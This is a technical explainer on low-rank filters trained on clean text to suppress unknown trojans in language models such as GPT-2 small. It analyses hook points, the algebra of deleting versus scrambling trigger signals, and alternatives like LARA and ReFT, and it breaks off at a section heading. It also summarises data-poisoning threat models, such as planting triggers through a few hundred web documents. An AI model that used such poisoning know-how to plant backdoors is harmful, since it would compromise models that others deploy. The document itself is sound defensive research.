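# Learned filters between transformer layers: how they suppress unwanted behaviour and where they work best

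## What a filter between layers is

A learned filter is a small module trained inside a language model while the model's own weights stay frozen. At one chosen place in the model, it alters the activations, the numbers the model computes on the way from input text to output text, before they reach the later layers. The filter is meant for cases where the owner of a model suspects that it has some unwanted behaviour but does not know which inputs trigger it. The usual fix is to collect inputs that produce the bad output and train the model to respond to them differently, which the owner cannot do without those inputs.

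Hernandez (2024), in *If You Don't Understand It, Don't Use It*, proposed filters for the hardest version of this problem, the trojan. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone plants through the training data and that appears when the input contains a particular trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a harmless example in the language model Gaperon-8B, which switches from English to French after a Latin phrase of nine tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who did not know the phrase would be unlikely to type it.

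### How a trojan gets in

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of a language model's training, and most of its text comes from the public web, where outsiders can add to it. Even a small addition can change how the model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents that had gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the finished model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

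Later training on clean text does not reliably undo the damage. Souly and colleagues found that it weakened a language-switching trojan only slowly. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which attackers controlled 0.1% of the pre-training data. Three of their four aims (gibberish on demand, false beliefs and the leaking of prompts) measurably outlasted the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Testing does not necessarily reveal the damage either. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared poisoned models with clean ones on ordinary inputs and found no sign of the planted behaviour in the capability scores.

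An owner could also search for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a method that reconstructs triggers from poisoned text the model has memorised. The method flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and none of 13 clean models, but it mainly suits fixed triggers and comes with no guarantee. A search can also get close to the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with a certain deployment marker. The search found a cluster of phrases about deployment, but none of them set off the behaviour.

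Hernandez assumes that the search has failed. In this threat model, the attacker can insert a small amount of arbitrary text into the pre-training data, realistically far less than 1–2% of it. For example, the attacker could post a programming tutorial on a blog, with trigger words and bad sample code for a code-completion model to learn. The attacker then loses access to the model, but may control its inputs once it is in service. The owner has full access to the weights and may change anything, but has far less data to work with and never learns which trojans are present. The defence must also be cheap enough for a business to run, so Hernandez allows it to slow the model down only by a limited amount.

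This report uses several terms from the same paper. The *trigger* is the input that sets off the trojan, and the *followup* is the text that the trojan then produces. One of Hernandez's triggers was the single word "Alpha", with a followup beginning "A great silence lies wildly ahead". *Clean data* is training text with no trojan examples in it. A trojan is *removed* if the followup no longer appears after the trigger, and *erased* only if the model no longer holds the behaviour at all. Hernandez distinguished the two because two of the planted followups almost never appeared after their triggers, yet adding random noise to the activations sometimes brought them out. Hernandez aimed for erasure but settled for removal because no available test could confirm erasure.

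### The block and the residual stream

Where a filter can go depends on how the model is built. Hernandez used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. It first turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, called an embedding. The vectors then pass through 12 blocks in sequence, which have the same structure but different weights. The textbook chapter *Transformers* gives 12 to 96 or more blocks as the usual range. Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 7 is the eighth block and layer 11 is the last. After layer 11, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

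A block has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, for instance from a trigger word to the words after it. The MLP part (for multilayer perceptron, a small two-stage neural network) works on each position separately. If h stands for the vectors that enter a block, a for the attention part and m for the MLP part, the vectors that leave the block are

**h' = h + a(h) + m(h + a(h))**

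The equation is easier to read as two steps. The attention part computes a(h) from the incoming vectors, and the block adds the result to h. The MLP part then takes that sum, h + a(h), as its input, and the block adds its result too. The equation leaves out normalisation, a rescaling of the vectors before each part. *Adapters Strike Back* (Steitz and Roth, 2024) also leaves it out when describing image models with this structure. This omission matters little for working out where information can travel, but it matters more when an intervention deletes much of a vector, because the rescaling then enlarges whatever is left.

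The bare h at the start of the equation means that a block adds to the vectors it receives instead of replacing them. After all 12 blocks, the vector at a position is the original embedding plus 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs. This running sum is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all parts of the model exchange information through it. Whatever a part adds to the stream stays there unless a later part adds its negative.

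Suppose layer 2 computes a signal meaning "the trigger was here" and adds it to the stream. Every block from layer 3 onwards can read that signal. A module that alters only the attention output of layer 6 does not affect it, because the signal is carried in h, which the module leaves unchanged. If the module instead alters the stream after layer 6, its input includes the signal and everything else the model has computed about the text so far.

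### Hook points

A *hook point* is a named place inside a block where software can read or change activations. The names below come from TransformerLens, the interpretability library that Hernandez used. Its documentation page *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists most of them with their shapes, including some as older aliases.

| Hook point | Name in TransformerLens | Place in the equation | Numbers per token in GPT-2 small |
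|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the block | resid_pre | h | 768 |
| Attention result before its last matrix | z | inside a | 768, over all heads |
| Attention output | attn_out | a(h) | 768 |
| MLP before its nonlinearity | mlp pre | inside m | 3,072 |
| MLP after its nonlinearity | mlp post | inside m | 3,072 |
| MLP output | mlp_out | m(h + a(h)) | 768 |
| Residual stream after the block | resid_post | h' | 768 |

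The attention part has several units called heads that work in parallel, and z holds their results just before a final matrix turns them into the attention output. Hernandez placed the attention filters at z. The MLP expands its input to four times the width, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and then shrinks the result back to 768, which is why two of the table's rows list a greater width than the rest. The residual stream after one block is the residual stream before the next, so resid_post at layer 7 and resid_pre at layer 8 are two names for the same vectors.

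A *location*, in Hernandez's usage, is a block number together with a hook point. Both are needed to say where a filter sits.

### In series and in parallel

A filter takes in the activations at one location and returns activations of the same shape. It is connected *in series*: the rest of the model receives the filter's output in place of the original activations. For a filter F on the residual stream after a block, the next block receives F(h') where it would have received h'. For a filter on the attention output, the block becomes

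**h' = h + F(a(h)) + m(h + F(a(h)))**

with F appearing twice because the MLP part also reads the attention output. In Hernandez's experiments the filter handles each token position separately. It cannot compare one token with another, so it can act on a trigger only as far as the vector at a given position already carries some trace of it.

A module *in parallel* reads the activations at some point, computes a correction, and adds it to what the model computes anyway. Steitz and Roth write out this arrangement for an adapter, a small module for teaching a frozen model a new task, which runs alongside the MLP part. If x is the stream after attention, m the MLP part and P the adapter, the block's output is x + m(x) + P(x). If a parallel module outputs only zeros, the model behaves exactly as it did before. A module in series on the residual stream that outputs only zeros erases everything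 the model had computed up to that point.

Hernandez calls the module a "LoRA filter" but warns readers not to confuse it with LoRA, so "low-rank filter" is a safer name. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a popular fine-tuning method that takes little compute. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns the product of two thin matrices, A and B, alongside it, so that an input x gives Wx + BAx. The learned part can be folded into W after training. Hernandez's filter also uses two thin matrices, but it projects the activations down to a smaller number of dimensions, r, and back up to full width, with no parallel path around it.

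The adapter literature also uses "sequential" for something in between. *Towards Optimal Adapter Placement for Efficient Transfer Learning* (Nowak, Mercea and colleagues, 2024) defines a sequential adapter that changes activations z to z + A(z), where A is the adapter. The module sits in series because later layers receive only its output. But that output contains the original z in full, so the module can remove something only by adding its negative. Hernandez's filter has no such built-in copy, so anything it fails to pass on is lost, including information that the model needs for ordinary text.

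To train a filter, Hernandez inserted it into the model, froze everything else, and ran ordinary next-word prediction on stories with no trojan examples, so no trigger appeared with its followup. A trigger word could still appear in an ordinary story. Hernandez suspects that "Charlie", one of the five triggers, was a common name in the dataset.

### Three other ways to intervene

Three of the other methods of changing activations come up repeatedly as comparisons or as evidence about where a trojan's signal is.

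*Zero ablation* sets all the activations at a location to zero. This is fairly mild on an attention output, because h still gets through on its own, but drastic on the residual stream, because the model's next-word prediction no longer depends on the prompt. Triggers then can't work, but the model can't continue the prompt sensibly either. Hernandez included zero ablation to show how well a filter could do if it only discarded dimensions.

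*Steering* adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, to influence its output. The vector usually represents something recognisable, such as a language or a tone. A related method, ablation, removes a single direction from the activations and leaves the rest unchanged. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used both methods on models with a planted behaviour, which was to switch language after a trigger. Deleting selected directions from the residual stream suppressed the switch after the trigger, and activating some of them caused the switch without the trigger.

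*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another. A researcher might run the model once with the trigger and once without, then copy the residual stream after layer 7 from the first run into the second. If the followup now appears, the copied activations were enough to cause it. Repeating this at other locations shows where the signal is, but the researcher must know the trigger, and the owner in Hernandez's threat model does not.

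### Two claims about where filters work

Hernandez reports in the paper's abstract that filters "work best on the residual stream and the latest layers". These are two claims, and either could be true without the other. First, within a given block, a filter hooked to the residual stream should remove trojans more often than one hooked to the attention or MLP part. Second, at a given hook point, a filter in a late block should do better than one in an early block.

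Hernandez is more cautious in the body of the paper than in the abstract, calling the advantage of later layers slight, limiting the advantage of the residual stream mainly to the middle layers, and concluding that neither advantage is totally clear. This is partly because Hernandez tried only z, inside the attention part, in the very early layers, and so had no early residual-stream filter to compare with a late one. A poor result at layer 2 could therefore come from the layer or from the hook point. Hernandez acknowledges this and adds that one of the two factors may matter more than the other.

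A filter should be judged on both whether it stops the followup and whether it leaves ordinary text intact. Zero ablation on the residual stream completely stops the followup but completely fails to preserve ordinary text. Hernandez measured suppression by comparing completions with the expected followup, but checked the effect on ordinary text only by reading completions to see whether they looked reasonable for GPT-2, leaving benchmark tests to future work.

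## How a low-rank filter removes a signal, and why clean text can train it

Hernandez's low-rank filter is a pair of linear layers with a narrow middle. For the activation vector h at one token position, its output is

**F(h) = U(Dh + b) + c**

Here d is the width of the activations (768 in GPT-2 small's residual stream), and r is the rank, which the experimenter chooses. D is a matrix with r rows and d columns, so Dh is a list of r numbers. U is a matrix with d rows and r columns that turns the list back into a vector of width d. The biases b and c are constants that the filter adds regardless of the input.

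At d = 768 and r = 300, D and U have 230,400 weights each, or 460,800 together, and the biases add another 1,068. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, so the filter is less than 0.4% of the size of the model. The low rank matters because it limits what can pass through the filter, but it does not always save parameters. A single unrestricted 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, which is fewer than D and U have together at any rank above 384, and Hernandez mostly used ranks from 300 to 700.

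The formula expands to F(h) = UDh + (Ub + c), a single matrix UD applied to h, plus a constant. Since D has only r rows, it sends at least d − r independent directions to zero, and any part of h along those directions does not affect the output. That means at least 468 directions at rank 300 and at least 68 at rank 700.

Suppose a trigger adds a signal s·t to a clean vector h, where t is a direction (a vector of length 1) and s is the signal's strength. Because the filter has no nonlinear step, its output is F(h) + s·UDt. Whether the trojan gets past the filter therefore depends on UDt. If UDt is zero, the filter deletes the signal. If it equals t, the signal passes through unchanged. If it is any other vector, the later layers still receive a signal, but a different one from the signal that used to set off the followup.

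### The ideal filter: delete one direction

Hernandez guessed that at some location in the model, the size of the activations along a single direction v reflects whether the trojan is present or how the model should respond to it. The ideal filter would delete v and leave everything else alone. For a v of length 1, the matrix that does this is the projection

**I − vvᵀ**

where I is the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. Applied to h, the projection gives h − v(v·h). The number v·h measures how far h extends along v, and the projection subtracts exactly that much of v. A vector at right angles to v has v·h = 0 and comes through untouched, while v itself becomes v − v, or zero.

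This projection has rank 767 because it passes every direction but one. A filter of rank 700 deletes at least 67 more directions than the projection does, so none of the filters Hernandez tested could match it exactly. The gap is larger at the two hook points inside the MLP, where each token has 3,072 numbers and a filter of rank 700 deletes at least 2,372 directions.

A module in parallel has the opposite problem. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, worked out how closely a frozen linear layer plus a low-rank update can match a target matrix. The answer depends on the rank of the difference between the target and the frozen layer. Here the frozen part is I and the target is I − vvᵀ, so the difference is −vvᵀ, which has rank 1. A parallel update of rank 1 can therefore delete one direction exactly, while a filter in series needs rank 767 to do the same.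 But the parallel update can't delete two directions. A low-rank filter in series deletes many, whether or not anyone has identified them, so it suits an owner who doesn't know v.

Zeng and Lee show which matrices an adapter can represent, but they explicitly leave out whether training would find them. The same question arises for filters. Many low-rank filters can delete a given trojan direction, but the owner has to choose one using only clean text.

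### What clean text can teach a filter

The simplest way to use clean text is to train the filter to copy its input. Clean text produces activation vectors at the chosen location, and subtracting their mean μ gives the vectors x₁ to xₙ. Training then fits a matrix M of rank r to minimise the total squared error, the sum of ‖xᵢ − Mxᵢ‖².

If the outputs must lie in a given r-dimensional subspace, the nearest point to xᵢ in that subspace is its orthogonal projection, Pxᵢ, so the best M is P. By Pythagoras, ‖xᵢ‖² = ‖Pxᵢ‖² + ‖xᵢ − Pxᵢ‖². The first term of the sum is the squared length that the filter keeps and the second is the error, so minimising the error means keeping as much squared length as possible.

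The best filter keeps the r perpendicular directions along which clean activations vary most and drops the rest. Along any unit direction v, the clean activations xᵢ have a total squared length of vᵀCv, where C is the sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ. The r directions with the largest totals are the eigenvectors of C with the r largest eigenvalues, called the top r principal components. The filter's error is the sum of the eigenvalues it drops.

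This is the Eckart–Young theorem. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) apply it to networks that copy their input through a narrow middle layer in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, and also show that biases have the same effect as subtracting the mean. The best copying filter is therefore F(h) = μ + P(h − μ). The theorem determines only the product UD. Replacing D by GD and U by UG⁻¹, for any invertible r-by-r matrix G, gives the same filter, so the individual rows of D have no meaning.

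For a trojan direction t, the filter now gives UDt = Pt. If t is at right angles to everything the filter keeps, Pt is zero and the trojan's signal disappears. This happens even though the trojan was never used in training, because the filter learned to remove directions that clean text hardly uses, and t happened to be among them. This is the best argument for training on clean text, but it assumes that the trojan's signal lies mostly outside the top r components, which the owner cannot check.

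An example in three dimensions shows how a filter can remove a trojan's signal completely or only partly. Suppose clean activations have zero mean and lie in the plane of the first two axes. The rank-2 filter that copies them best keeps that plane and drops the third axis, so it turns a trojan signal of (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0, 0). A signal of (0.6, 0, 0.8) has the same length, but part of it lies along the first axis, which the filter keeps in order to copy clean activations. The filter returns (0.6, 0, 0), which has 0.36 of the original squared length.

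The filter only partly removes the second trojan. Whether the remaining 0.36 is enough to produce the followup depends on how the later layers respond, which we can't work out from the filter's algebra. A linear filter treats the first axis the same way after a trigger as in an ordinary story, so deleting that axis to remove the remainder would also remove something the model uses on clean text.

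### Why gradient descent may not find this filter

The projection is the best copying filter, but in the example other filters also reach zero error. Clean activations have no third component, so what the filter does with the third axis doesn't affect its error on clean text. Which of these filters training produces depends on the initial weights and how training updates them. The argument that follows is a deduction from the formula; Hernandez neither made nor tested it.

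Hernandez trained the filters by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the filter's output for the i-th clean vector hᵢ. The chain rule then gives these gradients for the two matrices:

**gradient for D = sum over i of Uᵀgᵢhᵢᵀ**

**gradient for U = sum over i of gᵢ(Dhᵢ + b)ᵀ**

Multiplying the first gradient by t shows how a step changes Dt. Each term of the product contains the factor hᵢ·t, which is zero if no clean vector has a component along t. In that case no step changes Dt, so D maps t to the same vector at the end of training as at the start.

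U still changes, because its gradient has no factor of hᵢ·t. The filter's response to the trojan is therefore the trained U applied to the untrained Dt. In general this is neither zero nor t, so the filter scrambles the signal instead of deleting it.

This argument also holds with momentum, which only adds up earlier gradients. It therefore covers Hernandez's runs, which used stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The argument would not hold exactly for an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately.

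In the three-dimensional example, suppose the third column of D starts at (0.5, −0.4) and training turns the first two columns into the 2-by-2 identity. To reproduce clean vectors exactly, U must then copy its two inputs to the first two axes and output zero on the third. This filter turns the trojan (0, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.4, 0). The next table compares it with the projection and with a rank-3 filter that starts as the identity.

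| Vector entering the filter | Projection | Random start, rank 2 | Identity start, rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text: (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Trojan: (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, −0.4, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Trojan: (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, 0) | (1, −0.32, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |

All three filters copy clean text perfectly, so you couldn't distinguish them by testing on clean text. The randomly started filter in the last row increases the squared length of the trojan's signal from 1 to about 1.10.

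The closest published result concerns a single linear layer. *Identity Crisis* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) proved that a layer trained by gradient descent to copy one example will copy the part of any new input that lies along that example and multiply the rest by its initial random weight matrix. The effect persisted after training on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The single-layer network could copy new digits and blends of digits, but failed on other kinds of image.

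Hernandez's filter has two layers and a narrow middle, so the proof does not apply to it directly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a single training example, two-layer networks also tended to give noise on unfamiliar inputs. Deeper networks, including purely linear ones, instead tended to give the same output for every input, so the argument for scrambling may not apply to deeper filters.

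### Random and identity starts

Hernandez used PyTorch's default initialisation, which draws each weight of a linear layer with n inputs uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, so the average squared weight is 1/(3n). Before training, then, D multiplies the squared length of t by r/(3d) on average, and U multiplies the result by d/(3r). The rank r cancels out, leaving a factor of 1/9, so an unseen signal leaves the untrained filter at about a third of its original length. Almost all of that points in new directions. When d = 768, the typical component left along t itself is only about 1% of the original length.

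Training then changes U, so these figures describe only the start. They suggest one reason why a higher rank doesn't necessarily let more of a trojan through, which would fit Hernandez's finding that rank made little difference in most cases. The untrained filter also scrambles and shortens clean vectors. Training has to restore them, but it has no examples that would make it restore the trojan.

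By contrast, a filter that starts as the identity, with r = d, D and U both set to the identity matrix, and zero biases, would let an unseen trojan through largely intact. If the loss measures copying error, it is already zero, so training changes nothing and the trojan passes through unchanged. If the loss measures next-word prediction, training can still alter the filter, but Dt remains equal to t. The first update to U doesn't affect t either, and any later effect is indirect.

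Starting a filter as the identity protects ordinary text from the first training step, which suits a module that should do no damage. For the same reason, it protects a trojan that clean text never activates. If this deduction is right, part of the effect of Hernandez's filters on trojans came from their random start rather than from what they learned. Training two filters at the same location, one from an identity start and one from a random start, would test this.

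Two methods can make the filter delete an unseen signal instead of scrambling it. The first is to start training from the projection onto the top principal components, so that Dt is zero at the start and stays zero. The second is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In Kunin and colleagues' paper, the data part of D's gradient contains XXᵀ, which is C in the notation above and gives zero when multiplied by an unseen t. The penalty adds 2λD to the gradient, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Each step then multiplies Dt by 1 − 2ηλ, where η is the learning rate, so Dt shrinks towards zero.

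A drawback of weight decay is that it also affects clean text. Kunin and colleagues proved that, at the optimum, directions with eigenvalues below λ disappear and those with larger eigenvalues are multiplied by 1 − λ/eigenvalue. *Minnorm training* (2018) gives some experimental support for removing untrained weights. In linear networks with too little data to determine every weight, the starting weights that training left unchanged increased error on new data. Decaying them eventually worked as well as deleting them by hand. Hernandez used no regularisation, so the filters had no such decay.

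### Rare directions are slow, not frozen

Real clean text is unlikely to leave any direction unused. Hernandez trained on about 30,000 stories, which supply far more activation vectors than the 768 needed to span the residual stream. If clean text has even a little variance in every direction, copying has a unique best solution when the eigenvalues are distinct, and the random start does not affect it. With enough training, a low-rank filter with a copying loss should then approach the projection onto the top r components, and it should delete the signal instead of scrambling it.

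But learning is slow in directions where the input varies little. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) solves the learning process for a single linear layer. Along each principal direction of the input, the influence of the starting weight shrinks in proportion to e^(−λₖt/τ), where λₖ is the variance in that direction, t is training time, and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as long to learn. In directions with zero variance, the starting weight never changes, and Advani and Saxe call the set of these directions a frozen subspace.

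In a filter, each of the two layers learns at a rate that also depends on the other's weights, so this formula is only a rough guide. Still, most of Hernandez's filters trained for a single pass over the data at a learning rate of 0.001, so their effect on a direction that clean text uses only occasionally could easily have stayed close to its random starting state.

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, found a similar pattern in a small nonlinear network with 4,810 parameters that classified images of digits. Along about 3,000 directions in parameter space, training left small changes to the starting weights almost unaltered. These changes had virtually no effect on the network's predictions for ordinary test images, but they clearly affected its predictions for random noise and for digits with inverted colours.

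These directions are combinations of a network's weights, not its activations, so the result doesn't show what happened in GPT-2. But it shows that what training leaves of the random initialization can have no visible effect on familiar inputs and still affect the output on unfamiliar ones. The activations after a trigger may be unfamiliar inputs for a filter trained on children's stories.

### Next-word loss and copying loss

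Hernandez trained the filters on the next-word loss, measured after all the later layers, rather than on a loss for copying their input. Both losses give the same form of gradient for D, with the factor hᵢ·t, so with either one the filter learns nothing about a direction that clean text never uses. The two losses differ in how they affect the directions that clean text does use.

A copying loss ranks directions by variance, which may not match their importance to the model. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) shows this mismatch in GPT-2 small. Replacing the value of the top principal component of the residual stream before layer 10 with one from a different text, at every position after the first, hardly changed the model's predictions. Doing the same to any of the other 29 leading components had a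 larger effect. A copying filter would keep the top component before all others, whereas a next-word loss gives it little weight after the first position.

The same paper trained sparse autoencoders, modules that rebuild an activation vector from a few items in a large dictionary of directions. One version learned to copy the activations. Another was trained through the frozen later layers, much as Hernandez's filters were, to preserve the original model's final predictions rather than to predict the actual next word. This prediction version discarded more of what the model didn't need. For two autoencoders at layer 6 that harmed next-word prediction about equally, it used 27.5 dictionary items per token on average, while the copying version used 69.4.

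It also changed the information it kept. Activations in later layers differed from the original much more than with the copying version, although the final predictions were about as good. Training from different random seeds gave quite different dictionaries. Braun and colleagues conclude that the model may compute its predictions in a different way. When they added a penalty for changing the later activations, the computation stayed much closer to the original, with little loss in performance.

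Some of the difference was in scale. At layer 10, the copying version returned vectors with 0.91 of their original length on average (excluding the first position), while the prediction version returned 0.15. The model still works with these shorter vectors because it rescales the residual stream before each part of a block uses it. But later blocks still add outputs of roughly full size, so everything the earlier layers computed makes up a smaller share of the sum. A filter trained through the later layers could weaken a trojan's signal in the same way, along with everything else from earlier layers. Nobody has reported whether Hernandez's filters did so.

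The two losses differ most when a trigger word occasionally appears in clean text. Suppose the word activates direction t and the model begins to predict the followup, but the story continues normally. A copying loss treats any change to t as an error, so training preserves t if it is among the directions the filter has room to keep. A next-word loss penalises the model for predicting the followup, so training weakens whatever in the filter's output led to that prediction. Clean text then trains the filter directly against the trojan, even if the owner doesn't know about the trigger. The effect may be small if the trigger is rare, for the reason Advani and Saxe give.

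Next-word training also acts as a small amount of fine-tuning, because the filter can lower its loss by moving the model towards the clean stories. Training the filter to copy doesn't have this side effect, since a perfect copy leaves the model unchanged. A drop in trojan followups after next-word training could therefore come partly from a general shift towards story text.

Hernandez tried the copying approach briefly. The trojans survived when activations passed through ready-made sparse autoencoders, trained on copies of GPT-2 without trojans, and through autoencoders trained on the experiment's own data. This is weak evidence against copying itself, because Hernandez changed the architecture as well as the loss. Sparse autoencoders usually have far more dictionary directions than the activations have dimensions (60 times as many in Braun and colleagues' work), so they lack the narrow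 middle that forces a low-rank filter to drop something. Hernandez lists the difference between the two kinds of training as an open question.

### Dropping a signal or interfering with it

Hernandez considered two explanations of how filters remove trojans. The first is that the filter drops the directions that carry the trojan. Hernandez came to think this was clearly wrong, because filters generally removed trojans better than zero ablation, which drops every direction where it is applied. The second is that the filter sends "negative interference" to later layers, where it cancels the trojan's information.

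A low-rank filter could suppress a trojan by removing its signal, t, or by adding a constant that makes other words more likely. Any filter with r below d must drop some directions, and t is among them if Dt is zero. If Dt is not zero, the filter passes on UDt in place of t. In either case, it also adds the constant Ub + c at every token, whether or not the trigger is present. Next-word training can shape this constant to make ordinary story words more likely, and these would compete with the followup even if the filter did not respond to the trojan itself.

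Which explanation is more plausible depends on the hook point. On the residual stream, dropping the signal is enough, because the later layers have nothing left to cancel unless another token position still carries it. On an attention output, part of the signal may bypass the filter. A filter that only drops directions leaves that part intact, as zero ablation does, so to stop the followup it would have to add something that counteracts the signal downstream. Hernandez's comparison with zero ablation is therefore evidence against dropping on an attention output, but not on the residual stream.

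The algebra makes it unlikely that the filter interferes by cancelling t exactly, because a filter trained on text without the trigger has no examples from which to learn the exact negative of t. Scrambling the signal or adding a constant push towards story text needs no such examples. Both are less dependable than deletion, because their effect on the followup depends on how the later layers respond.

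A researcher who knows the trigger could tell these possibilities apart by running the model with and without the trigger and comparing the filter's inputs and outputs. If the inputs differ but the outputs are almost the same, the filter has dropped the signal. If the outputs differ along new directions, the filter has scrambled the signal. Replacing Ub + c with the constant from the best copying filter would show how much of the suppression comes from the push towards story text. Hernandez did not report these measurements and left the mechanism to future work.

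## Other filter designs: additive corrections, computed projections and gates

Hernandez's filter passes activations through a bottleneck, discards what the bottleneck cannot represent, and is trained on clean text. Other researchers have built modules that add to the activation, overwrite a few of its directions, or switch on only for certain inputs. Most of these modules need examples of the behaviour they are meant to change. A model owner facing an unknown trojan has no such examples, so the data a design needs matters as much as its formula or the compute it uses.

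### Adding a correction

Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026), in *LARA*, describe a module that reads the residual stream, computes a low-rank correction and adds it back:

**h ← h + (α/r) · U D LN(h)**

D and U have the same shapes as in the low-rank filter. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size, and α is a fixed number. Ekin and colleagues set both α and r to 128, so the factor in front was 1. They set U to zero before training, so the module initially adds nothing.

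The experiment compared LoRA with six LARA modules placed among the 28 blocks of Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small chat model. The two methods trained similar numbers of parameters, 2.39 million for LARA and 2.18 million for LoRA. The first task was to predict program code, measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. On held-out code, perplexity fell from 5.34 to 1.70 with LARA and to 1.75 with LoRA. LoRA did better on general instructions, with a perplexity of 6.74 against 7.50 for LARA.

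The second task used pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model favoured the better answer, rose from 55% before training to 62.5% with LARA and 61.3% with LoRA. The test had only 256 pairs, so LARA led by three pairs. The results suggest that the two methods perform about equally, but they come from one small model and one collection of code.

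The output always includes the original activation, so the correction can be made stronger or weaker after training. Ekin and colleagues multiply the correction by a number γ, where 0 gives the original model and 1 gives the trained one. The table shows perplexity on code at several values of γ, for the six modules and for a single module in a middle layer.

| Strength γ | Six modules | One module |
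|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 1.5 | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 7.31 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 219.37 | 5.51 |

Between 0 and 1, the effect changes smoothly with the strength setting. At twice the trained strength, the six modules make the model worse at code than it was without them, and at three times they ruin it. A single module at triple strength leaves the model about as good at code as it was with no modules. Ekin and colleagues suspect that the error builds up from one module to the next, but they have no full explanation. There is therefore little room to suppress a behaviour more firmly by turning up the strength. The researchers also measured only perplexity here, so a setting of 0.5 may not produce behaviour halfway between the two models.

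They present the dial as something LoRA lacks. This is true once someone folds LoRA's update into the weights, but a separate LoRA update can be multiplied by a number just as easily, as the gated designs described below do. A low-rank filter in series can also have a dial if the owner mixes some of the original activation back in: h + γ(F(h) − h).

Ekin and colleagues tested LARA for teaching a model new tasks, not for suppressing trojans. Its formula suggests two difficulties with trojans. The first is that with the zero start, as with the identity start in the previous section, a trojan direction t that clean text never uses reaches the later layers largely unchanged.

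The second difficulty is that LARA computes its correction from the normalised vector LN(h), which does not preserve the size of h. Deleting a direction v requires subtracting exactly v(v·h), which scales with that size. A correction that deletes v exactly from vectors of one size therefore removes only half of it from vectors twice as large. In vectors half as large, it overshoots and reverses the component along v.

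Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, omit the normalisation. Their module adds Uφ(Dh) to the stream after every block, where φ is either a nonlinear function or the identity. They compared the module and LoRA with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, on six reasoning tasks. On Llama-3.2-1B, the module averaged 0.2 points below full fine-tuning and LoRA 2.2 points below, although LoRA trained about eleven times as many parameters as the module. On Gemma-3-1B, the module was 0.7 points below and LoRA 1.7. On the larger models, LoRA slightly outperformed full fine-tuning.

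They also found that the nonlinear function made little difference in models of 1.7 billion parameters or more, so a linear module seems to be enough for adapting a model to a labelled task. It is unclear whether a linear module is also enough for removing a trojan, since these tasks all came with correct answers to train on.

### Overwriting a few directions

Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, keeps most of the activation and replaces the rest. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, give its main version as

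**Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)**

The r rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors, and they are the directions the method edits. Rh measures how far h extends along each one. The formula replaces those amounts with Wh + b, where W and b are learned in training. With a single direction v, it becomes h − v(v·h) + v(w·h + b), where w is the single row of W. If w and b are zero, this reduces to the ideal projection I − vvᵀ from the previous section, so ReFT can delete a direction exactly.

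The training data consist of prompts paired with the outputs the model should give. Wu and colleagues apply the edit only at a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, whereas Hernandez's filters act at every position. The compute needed for Wu's edit therefore doesn't grow with the prompt's length, but restricting the edit to these positions could be a weakness against a trojan. If the trigger is in the middle of a long prompt, the edit doesn't change the vector at the trigger and can act only on information from the trigger that has reached later tokens.

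On eight commonsense tasks with LLaMA-7B, Wu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 80.2% for ReFT, which trained parameters equal to 0.031% of the model's size, and 74.7% for LoRA, which trained 0.826%. In tests by Adila and colleagues, ReFT did worse than LoRA on all four models, and on Llama-3.2-1B it averaged 6.5 points below full fine-tuning. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues searched for good layers and token positions, whereas Adila and colleagues applied ReFT at every layer to match their own module. ReFT's advantage may therefore depend on a search that requires a score to optimise, and an owner who cannot trigger the trojan has no score for its removal.

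### Projections computed from labelled examples

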